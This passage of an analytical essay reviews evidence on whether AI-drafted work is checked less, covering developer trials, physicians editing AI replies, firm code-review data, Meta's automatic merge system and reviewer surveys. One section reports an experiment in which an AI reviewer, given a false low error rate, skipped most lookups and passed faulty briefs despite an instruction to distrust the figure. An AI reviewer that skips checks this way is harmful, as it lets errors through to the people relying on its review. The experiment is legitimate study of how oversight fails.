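The mistaken estimates are relevant to premise 3 because a firm that had asked these developers how much time AI saved would have recorded a 20% saving and could have planned around it.

With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR's range is 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalyzed the data with a method designed for small groups and got a range that just includes zero. He also calculated that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks, a range this wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. After review, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes when they had used AI and 9.7 when they hadn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

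The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested tools from February to June 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both ranges included no effect.

METR thinks even these figures are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also discouraged people from joining. Developers who ran an agent while doing something else found it hard to say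 how long a task had taken.

The missing tasks matter for the claim as well as for the average. On those tasks, AI may save time even after a thorough review, or developers may have stopped reading the code closely. METR didn't audit the finished work for errors that review had missed, so its results don't show which is true.

### Doctors editing replies to patients

In most trials nobody knows how many errors a reviewer missed, but researchers can find out by planting errors in the drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues did this with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained an error, either a factual mistake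 or a potentially harmful omission.

According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. That is 7 to 9 physicians per draft, so roughly six others must have edited the draft but left the error in. A record that a clinician edited a reply is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

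In the same study, 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% considered them safe. Both opinions are understandable, since the physicians hadn't noticed most of the errors. The simulation shows that a conventional review process can fail, but it doesn't test premise 4, because it didn't compare physicians with different amounts of time or different reasons to hurry.

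Clinicians did much better with AI-drafted consultation notes. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations, and in another comparison the AI drafted a note of a 15-minute consultation in about a minute. This fits premise 1. Clinicians may have done better because errors were so common in these notes that a reviewer could hardly conclude that checking was unnecessary. A clinician who has just seen the patient can also compare the note with her own memory, whereas a reply to a patient may depend on facts she would have to look up.

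### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Experimenters can control what an AI reviewer believes more precisely than what a human reviewer believes. Lijo tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of short financial briefs written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from filings published after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs.

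The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

In the main test, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) were faulty. Lijo had the reviewer check the same drafts with a true description of the drafter's record and with a false one.

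| | Told 30% (true) | Told 3% (false) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average lookups, out of 9 | 9 | About 1.8 |
| Reviews with no lookup | 0 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Finished briefs with a wrong figure | 0% | 22.5% |

With the false rate, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and passed 9 of the 12 faulty drafts. In the units of its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later losses. It corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed an error, so it missed errors because it checked fewer lines, not because it judged the evidence more leniently.

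Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

This is the clearest demonstration that over-trust alone can make a reviewer faster and worse. Only the stated error rate changed, while the drafts and the penalties for time and errors stayed the same. The pattern that premise 4 attributes to pressure can therefore occur without pressure.

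In a separate set of 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and varied it. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of the reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half, and from 10% upwards it always did. The search model predicts a gradual increase in checking.

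Partial checks would have been useful. In another part of the experiment, a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors because the reviewer was good at guessing which line to examine. If 3% of drafts really did contain an error, sending them all unread would lose an average of 18 minutes per draft, while a full check would take 27 minutes. One lookup would take 3 minutes and leave an expected loss of about 12, for a total of about 15 minutes.

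Lijo's reviewer partly fits Hollnagel's expectation that a machine would make the trade-off by algorithm. It received explicit prices and switched from no checking to full checking near the point where those prices balanced. At the 2% error rate, it wrote out the comparison in all 20 reviews in which it made at most one lookup. But nobody had programmed it to check either everything or nothing, and the instruction to distrust the stated record didn't have the effect its designer might have expected. People who configure an AI reviewer can influence how it balances efficiency and thoroughness, but they still need to test what it does.

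The experiment used one reviewer model on one kind of task, with planted errors and prices written into the instructions, so it doesn't show how people would behave, or an AI reviewer given no prices. Lijo also found that AI review can cancel out a saving. Having Haiku write the briefs and Sonnet check them took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write them alone, and no errors got through either way.

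### Months, targets and colleagues

Experiments rarely last long enough for people to develop habits. A sentence in its instructions gave Lijo's reviewer false confidence, whereas people usually develop it over months of seeing drafts that seemed fine. Errors were also common in these studies, occurring in 20% of the AI's maze answers, 22% of the doctors' drafts and 30% of the briefs in Lijo's main test. Lijo cites visual search research in which people often missed rare targets. Someone who sees one faulty draft in 200 may therefore miss a larger share of errors than the doctors did, even if she starts out just as careful.

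The rewards in these experiments also differ from those at work. Bonuses were for correct answers, and METR paid its developers by the hour, so working slowly did not reduce their pay. An employee with a target for time saved may gain from finishing early. None of these experiments was the most direct test of premise 4, which would give one group such a target and compare the errors it missed with those missed by a group without one.

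A time limit is also a poor substitute for a queue. It stops everyone after the same number of minutes, whereas a reviewer with a queue can spend longer on a draft by making other people wait. In an experiment, nobody is waiting for the next answer, so a participant who skims benefits only herself. METR's developers did have colleagues who might catch what they missed, but the trial didn't vary whether a second review would take place, so it can't show whether expecting one made them check AI drafts less.

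## Records of code review in firms that adopted AI

Software firms often have the savings targets and queues that those experiments lacked. Their systems also record when a programmer submits a pull request, who comments on it, how often it goes back for changes and when someone approves it. If pressure to keep the time saved leads people to check less, as in premise 4, review should get lighter after a firm adopts coding agents, but in the largest study of such records it got slower.

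### Comparing firms before and after

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the work-tracking program Jira.

Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so researchers can use those that hadn't yet adopted them to estimate what would have happened without the agents. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between spring and summer, the time to approve a pull request rises from 20 hours to 30 at the first firm and from 20 to 22 at the second. The method attributes 8 of the first firm's 10 extra hours to the agents.

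The method works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because buying agents involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, which take longer at some firms than others for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they started an ambitious new product, since the new product would also lengthen the queue for review.

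In the August version, agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, commits (saved changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants, which suggest code while a programmer types, had much smaller effects. The number of finished tasks did not clearly rise with either kind of tool, and for agents the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton checked whether the tasks had simply become bigger and found no sign of it.

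The paper's abstract reports that review took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news article about the study, puts the increase in review time at 49%. A November revision of the paper added five more months of data. The November figures below come from Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, an essay by a writer on software design.

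| Change after adopting agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms), from Woodruff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49%, from the French article | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | More | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | No clear rise, at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Bug reports per developer | – | No significant change |

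The November estimate for finished tasks is slightly above the highest value consistent with the August data. The newer data include months in which firms probably had better agents and used them more, so both versions could be accurate for their own periods. Both support premise 1, because coding sped up and review didn't.

### Did reviewers become stricter?

These results count against the simple version of the claim, in which reviewers skim to keep the time AI saves. Approvals took longer, and comments and requests for changes increased, whereas skimming should have had the opposite effects. Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew the statement after reading the paper.

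Firms also moved people toward review. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The August version found no detectable change in employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforces.

It is harder to tell whether reviewers read more carefully. In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews lasted 58.5% longer. If reviewers had spent 58.5% more working time on each of 35.7% more pull requests, review labour would have more than doubled. It rose by 43.4%, so much of the extra time probably went to something else, such as waiting for the programmer to revise the code. The number of lines rose by 44%, so if the two figures are comparable, reviewers spent roughly as much time per line as before.

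More comments and revisions also don't prove that standards rose, because a reviewer with unchanged standards sends back more work when the drafts are worse. Chen and Stratton's model allows for AI lowering the quality of code submitted for review. The number of bug reports suggests that reviewers coped, because it would have risen by about a third if the same share of pull requests had led to bug reports as before.

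It would count against the ETTO principle's prediction about longer queues if drafts simply waited for review, and this result is close to that. It is good evidence that a typical firm in this data didn't cut back on checking in response to agents. But it doesn't cleanly refute the prediction, because the drafts changed along with the queue and the firms put more labour into review.

### Why the pressure remains

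With AI tools, these firms produce 44% more code but perhaps 14% more finished work. Woodruff reports a simulation, from the November version, of what could happen over the next five years. In it, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A firm in the second case would produce about 2.8 times as much as one in the first.

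Hiring more reviewers may not remove the bottleneck in code review, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code, and new staff need time to learn it. AI reviewers haven't removed it either. About 79% of the firms had adopted them, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Woodruff points out that a firm can speed up review either by making changes smaller, writing better tests and giving reviewers tools that help them understand the code, or by approving more changes automatically and setting a target for time to merge. Both approaches reduce the approval time that managers see, and the difference between them may take months to appear.

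Firms also face some pressure to review code more thoroughly. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the firm required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

The records therefore show that firms let the review queue grow at least until August 2026, but not how long they will tolerate this. Someone who believes premise 4 could always reply that firms will cut back on checking later, so it helps to specify in advance what evidence would count. If approval times later fall while bug reports rise, firms have been cutting back on checking, but if bug reports don't rise, review has probably become more efficient.

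### From commits to releases

The gap between code and finished work also appears in public projects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. They separated three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work interactively with a developer, and agents that work on their own. With all three, commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%.

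Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, gives more of the figures for the earlier tools.

| Tools in use | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | +228% | +40% | – | +10% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | +741% | +140% | +65% | +20% |
| All three | – | +180% | – | +30% |

In these public projects, lines of code grew so much faster than pull requests with interactive agents that the average pull request would be about five times as long. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, the average pull request grew by only about 6%. Reviewers of the public projects may therefore have a harder job than the firms' reviewers.

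Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at 0.25 it isn't easy. The usual formula with this elasticity, if both inputs matter equally, is

output = ((*A*⁻³ + *L*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

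where *A* is the AI's contribution and *L* is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. If *A* rises to 2.8, the same increase as in commits, and *L* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited *A* would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for this illustration, but the example shows how an enormous increase in code can lead to a modest increase in releases.

The human step that limits releases could be something other than review, since people also have to decide what to build, combine the parts and publish the result. Developers may also put more into each release. Quartz (2026) lists further limits: the study leaves out firms' internal software, and code written today may be released months later. Autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap between gains in coding speed and delivery speed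 than of how thoroughly anyone checked the code.

### Meta lets some changes skip human review

Chen and Stratton's averages can hide firms that responded differently. Meta has described its own response in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). In one year, the amount of code in each change that a person merged grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. AI agents were responsible for over 80% of the increase in the number of changes. Together, these figures would mean about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

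Meta's engineers concluded that people could no longer read most changes. They built a system called RADAR that merges some of them without human review. For most code written by AI, it works in three stages:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law, and sources without a good record.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in live products, and RADAR rejects those above a threshold.
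3. A language model reads the change. It must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any stage goes to a person. One that passes them all merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. RADAR also considers code written by people, but by default only the 5% with the lowest risk scores.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR takes only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't by themselves make a strong case for automatic review. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have an incident rate about one-fourteenth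 of the flagged group's, regardless of who reviewed them.

Meta hasn't reported a randomized test of whether human review would have prevented more incidents. Such a test would send a random half of the eligible changes to people and compare the results. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents, and the wording suggests that they found none a human reviewer would have caught. The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. This may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long.

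The clearest evidence for premise 4 in these records comes from Meta, whose engineers say that the volume of AI-written code led them to remove people from some reviews. This doesn't establish that the reviews became less thorough, because automated checks replaced the human ones and Meta monitors how often the merged changes fail. Meta's approach is similar to the policy recommended in the queueing model, in which a reviewer with a longer queue lets more low-risk drafts through.

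Meta also relaxed the threshold so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, up from the safest 25%, and one part of the company effectively stopped using the risk score for changes written by bots. Adams and colleagues report that safety held up, though they didn't test this statistically. A series of such relaxations could become the drift toward danger that Rasmussen described. Meta does count reversals and incidents, so it has some chance of noticing if it relaxes the rules too much.

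### AI reviewers in open-source projects

Many projects now use AI to review code as well as to write it. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer took part, after language models began commenting on code, and after agents arrived that can also look up related files and run tests.

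One study found no combination of people and AI that beat human-only review in both speed and quality. In the latest period, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents were faster in two of the three groups of projects. But most combinations that included AI had more "review smells", warning signs such as an empty description, more than three rounds of requested changes or a change of more than 500 lines.

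The speed result depends partly on how Zhong and colleagues measure speed. They divide the number of days until a decision by the size of the change in thousands of lines. A 200-line change that takes one day scores 5 days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change that takes two days scores 2, so the second counts as much faster although it took twice as long. Reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes, so size alone could make them look faster. It could also make them look worse, because a larger change is more likely to exceed 500 lines.

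Another warning sign is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. This is useful for spotting two colleagues who always approve each other's work, but an AI reviewer that looks at every pull request triggers it automatically. The study shows that the familiar weaknesses of code review remain after firms add AI reviewers, but it can't show that more errors escaped, because none of the six signs counts bugs.

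Two other studies compare pull requests written by agents with those written by people. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects merged an average of 34.5% of agents' pull requests without human review, against 30.5% of people's. The agents' pull requests also moved through review faster and drew less discussion per line. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, and a person took part in 42% of those reviews, so about 30% of agents' pull requests had any recorded human review. A person took part in 47% of the recorded reviews of people's pull requests in the same projects.

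These figures give very different impressions of how much agent-written code people look at, partly because of which projects were chosen and how reviews were counted. The programmer who runs an agent may read its code closely, and researchers can count that as a review or as part of writing the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that some defensible choices suggest projects treat agents' work much like anyone else's, while others suggest that mostly the agent's operator, or nobody, reviews it. In both studies, the gap between agents' and people's code is only four or five percentage points, as much open-source code goes without human review whoever writes it.

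### Can review get longer while more changes skip it?

Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reports the most alarming numbers. Its *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged with no review by a person or an AI rose by 31.3%. The median time in review rose by 441.5% and comments per pull request by 25%. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), based on newer data, puts the rise in unreviewed merges at 76.3%.

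Faros sells a remedy for the problems it describes. Its method is also weaker than Chen and Stratton's because it has no comparison group, so anything else that changed over the two years can look like an effect of AI. Faros reported only statistically significant results, which tends to favour large effects, and it doesn't give the initial share of pull requests that skipped review.

Some of Faros's numbers are hard to reconcile. In its first report, monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. Both could be true of the same teams only if the number of pull requests had fallen by more than half, but Faros reports that merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The figures probably come from different sets of teams or from averages that can't be combined this way.

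The average review can get longer while more pull requests skip review, and the skipping can itself raise the average. Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests a week. Half are small and spend one hour in review, and half are large and spend five, so the average is 3 hours. If 30 of the small ones skip review, the average for the other 70 rises to almost 3.9 hours, or 29% longer. This happens even though nobody is reading more carefully and the total time in review has fallen from 300 hours to 270.

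This effect is too small to explain Chen and Stratton's results unless a great many changes began to skip review. If the share that skips rises from 10% to 13%, about the increase Faros found, the average in this example rises by about 2%. Starting from 30%, as in some open-source projects, the same proportional increase raises the average by about 11%. Chen and Stratton found an increase of about 50%, along with more comments. Review must therefore have slowed for the changes that still received it, even if more changes skipped it.

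The two sources may be describing different parts of the same response, in which firms keep up their checks on most changes but drop them on others. Average review time would not reflect the skipped reviews, because they have no duration to record. Firms would also need to report the share of changes that nobody reviewed and how risky those changes were.

Whether the skipped reviews did much harm is less clear. In Faros' newer data, unreviewed merges had risen further, but incidents per pull request were up by only 14.5%, compared with 242.7% in the earlier report. Monthly incidents rose by 125.4%, mostly because there were more changes. If skipping reviews were the main cause of failures, the rate per change should have become worse. Faros also found 54% more bugs per developer in its first report, while Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the November version of their Harvard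 paper. The Harvard result deserves more weight because it has a comparison group, although it could still be consistent with some increase.

### What the logs leave out

A reviewer who opens a pull request at ten, goes to a meeting and approves it at noon leaves almost the same record as one who spends those two hours reading it. Comments are slightly better evidence of how closely someone read, but a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none, and AI reviewers tend to write many. Faros warns that its comment counts include both human and AI comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* adds that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving any trace.

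These studies also have little data on production failures. Woodruff says that Chen and Stratton's paper has data on bug reports but not on incidents, and a firm can have the usual number of bug reports and still suffer a serious outage. Some errors also take longer to surface than the periods these studies cover.

The firms are unusual because they pay for software that measures their engineering. Woodruff suspects that they are more disciplined than most. A two-person company that merges its agent's code without review is unlikely to appear in either data set. Faros says that teams with strong practices before AI fared no better than the rest, which would make the firms' discipline less of a concern, but that finding has the same weaknesses as Faros's other findings.

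The logs don't record motives either. Researchers have to ask a reviewer whether she approved a 600-line change in four minutes to meet a target or because she trusted the agent.

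## Surveys and interviews with reviewers

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* gives the most detailed account of what reviewers say about their own checking. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 of the company's developers in July and August 2026.

### Rushed reviews at one software company

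The survey covered how often reviewers ran into various problems and whether each had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI.

| What reviewers reported | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
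| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Someone merged a change they had wanted to review | 15% | 19% | 14% (could be chance) |

Reviewers report both more pressure and lighter checking, as premise 4 predicts. Newman and colleagues don't report whether the people who felt rushed were the ones who cut their reviews short, but some interviewees linked the two. One said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Interviewees said the pressure came not only from managers but also from the number of changes waiting, the habits of their team and their own wish not to hold other people up.

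Part of the extra work arises because some authors haven't read the code they submit. One interviewee recalled asking an author why they had chosen a particular approach and being told that the AI had done it and the author had left it that way. Another used to review code less strictly when it came from colleagues whose code usually worked, but now reads every change as if an intern had written it. The manager who approved the analyst's brief after a glance hadn't made that adjustment.

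Survey respondents were less negative than interviewees. Of the respondents, 47% said that missing context in pull request descriptions had become rarer, while 20% said it had become more common. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments and repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents were more likely to say that these problems had eased. Newman and colleagues had picked most of the interviewees for their heavy review loads, and some worked on old code that AI handles badly, so their experiences may have been worse than those of most reviewers.

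In the survey, 71% of reviewers said they now concentrate more on high-level matters, such as design and whether a change does what its author intended. This makes a review less thorough unless tests or AI reviewers catch the smaller errors. Some interviewees had made the shift because they trusted AI to catch those errors, and others because they no longer had time to read everything.

### AI review and the workload

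About 82% of these developers had used AI for review. In the part of the survey on AI review, 78% said that it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it made them faster. Yet Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and finding the volume easier to handle. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. One interviewee had built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

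Reviewers can fall behind even when AI makes each review faster. If AI cuts the time per review by 20% but the number of pull requests rises by 36%, about the increase Chen and Stratton found, total review time still rises by 9%. AI review may also have made some people less careful, since 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

### Engineers at other firms

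A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% had clearly defined, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

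In the survey that produced the 47% figure, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the figure doesn't mean that nobody else looks at the code. But manual reviews vary in thoroughness. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they grasp its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

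Other surveys also find that reading every line has become impractical. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents. Only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code much as they reviewed other pull requests, though many of the rest checked some things more closely, such as whether a change was needlessly large. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users said that AI hadn't reduced the time they spend on code review. One participant complained that colleagues save time by generating code and documents that other people then have to correct.

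### Checking in other kinds of work

Outside software, the person who asks for a draft is often the only one who checks it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during about 60% of them. Critical thinking here included setting goals and improving prompts as well as checking, but most of the examples involved judging the AI's output.

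People who were more confident that AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds, which is the difference between a 60% chance and about a 43% chance. People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report thinking critically, though this association was weaker. These are correlations, and some of the confidence in AI may have been justified. The survey didn't measure the quality of the AI's output, so its results can't distinguish over-trust from sound judgment.

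Lee and colleagues also asked why people had or hadn't thought critically, and sorted the written answers by theme. These are the most relevant reasons for not doing so:

| Reason | Participants who gave it, out of 319 |
| --- | --- |
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| They couldn't easily judge the output, for example because they didn't know the subject | 58 |
| The task was trivial | 55 |
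| They lacked time | 44 |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 |

Somebody who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT explained that another part of the team handled verification, an example of Hollnagel's rule "will be checked by someone else". In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 87 respondents (8.8%) agreed that somebody should check AI output, but left open who should do it and how much checking was enough. One respondent described a colleague who had used AI to summarize the respondent's own document and then asked whether the summary was correct.

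The largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), reached more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Of the employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, 24% "rarely" and 42% sometimes or more often. About 56% said they verify the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always. As in Lee's survey, people who trusted AI more at work engaged less critically with it.

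### Do people blame targets and managers?

There is some direct support for premise 3, that organizations measure the time that is easy to see. One of Newman's interviewees said that leaders assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes and that code review is "not factored into anything". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week when discussing the numbers that count in performance reviews. In the LeadDev survey, 30% of respondents said their organizations track how many tokens (units of text) their AI tools process, while 22% said theirs track errors that reach live products.

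Managers may also respond to the apparent time savings by expecting more work. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of software professionals, wrote that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". This comment shows rising expectations, but it doesn't show that the participant checked less as a result.

A sales worker in Lee's survey did connect the two. The worker had to reach a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time, and had little time left to think about the result. This is almost exactly the mechanism in premise 4. But only 44 participants mentioned a lack of time, about half as many as mentioned trust in AI. Most of them may have had ordinary deadlines rather than a target based on the time AI was supposed to save.

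People also skip checks under deadlines that have nothing to do with the business case for AI. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of short programming contests, participants who preferred to review AI's code in small pieces accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. Two research teams in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) said that time limits had led them to "plow ahead" instead of ensuring the quality of their work. These studies are small, but they suggest that people who normally check their work can stop doing so when time is short.

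*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) provides the clearest case of a management target. It followed a company whose leaders told its developers to double their output with AI. According to Newman and colleagues' summary of the study, the review load grew along with output, and AI review largely replaced human review. The company eventually came close to its target. The study attributes this to growing experience with AI and changes in review practice rather than to the mandate alone, so the target may have been only one reason people did less reviewing.

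Few surveys have asked directly about pressure to check AI output less. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports that 45% of early-career workers feel pressure to use AI, which is a different kind of pressure. The Melbourne and KPMG survey found that employees under more strain at work also used AI more complacently, but the correlation was 0.31, so strain accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) lists deadlines, competition and rising expectations as possible reasons for less attentive checking, but it is a plan for a study that has no results yet.

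The surveys therefore show that pressure is one reason for lighter checking, but not that it is the main one. It seems to matter more to software reviewers with a long queue than to office workers in general, who more often mentioned trust. Fatigue also contributes. In Newman's survey, 56% said that code review drains them more than it used to, and 53% that they have less patience and focus for it. Programmers' comments in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggest that one cause is having to work out the purpose of code whose author never had a clear reason for it, which would be just as tedious without a savings target.

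### Answering for the result

Some people check more because of AI. An interviewee in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reads results line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and finds the work harder than before. In Lee's survey, the most common motive for thinking critically was to avoid a bad outcome, cited by 116 of the 319 participants. One of them, a pharmacist, double-checked her professional development records because a mistake could lead to suspension.

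These answers fit premise 5 and the prediction that reviewers check more when they are personally accountable for errors they miss. If one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of LeadDev's respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it. Unclear responsibility is a problem because, if the requester and the approver each expect the other to take the blame, neither has much reason to look closely.

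### Why surveys can mislead in both directions

Most people would rather describe themselves as careful, and the Melbourne and KPMG researchers warn that even their anonymous survey may understate careless use. Reviewers also can't report errors they never noticed, as with the physicians who edited AI-drafted replies. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, employees with AI training were more likely to report inappropriate or complacent use (63% against 46%), but also more likely to say they regularly evaluate AI's output and their own use of it (53% against 40%). This may be partly because people who know more about AI are better at recognizing their own lapses.

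The choice of respondents can have a similar effect. Newman and colleagues invited developers who had recently commented on a pull request, so their survey probably missed many people who approve changes without commenting. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. People who care about good reviews may have been more likely to respond, but so may people who were fed up with reviewing.

Survey headlines tend to understate how carefully people check AI-generated work, especially when the publisher sells a solution. The *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) from Sonar, which sells tools for verifying code, emphasizes that only 48% of developers always check AI-assisted code before committing it. That figure counts only those who "completely agree" that they always check. The careers site Resume Now also groups its survey answers in a way that makes workers look more careless.

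| Survey | Headline | Answers behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar, 1,149 developers | Only 48% always check | Another 27% "somewhat agree" that they always check |
| Sonar, same developers | 96% don't fully trust AI's code to work correctly | Everyone except the 4% who "completely agree" that they trust it |
| Resume Now, US workers | 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output | 18% usually trust it as it is, and 17% review it when something seems off |

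CodeRabbit sponsored LeadDev's survey, and its chief executive told Kerner that nobody can read so much code line by line, "so people skim". That is a plausible explanation for why 58% of respondents don't understand every detail, but it is the chief executive's opinion, not something the respondents said. The survey may also have attracted engineers who already considered code review a problem.

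Researchers could get more reliable answers by asking reviewers about one recent change instead of their usual habits. They could ask a reviewer what she left unchecked in the last change she approved, and whether she would have checked it with another hour and no one waiting. If she says yes, that suggests she skipped it because of time pressure, whereas saying the change looked fine suggests she trusted it. Researchers could then compare her answers with a record of which files she opened.

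## Cases from law, consulting and software operations

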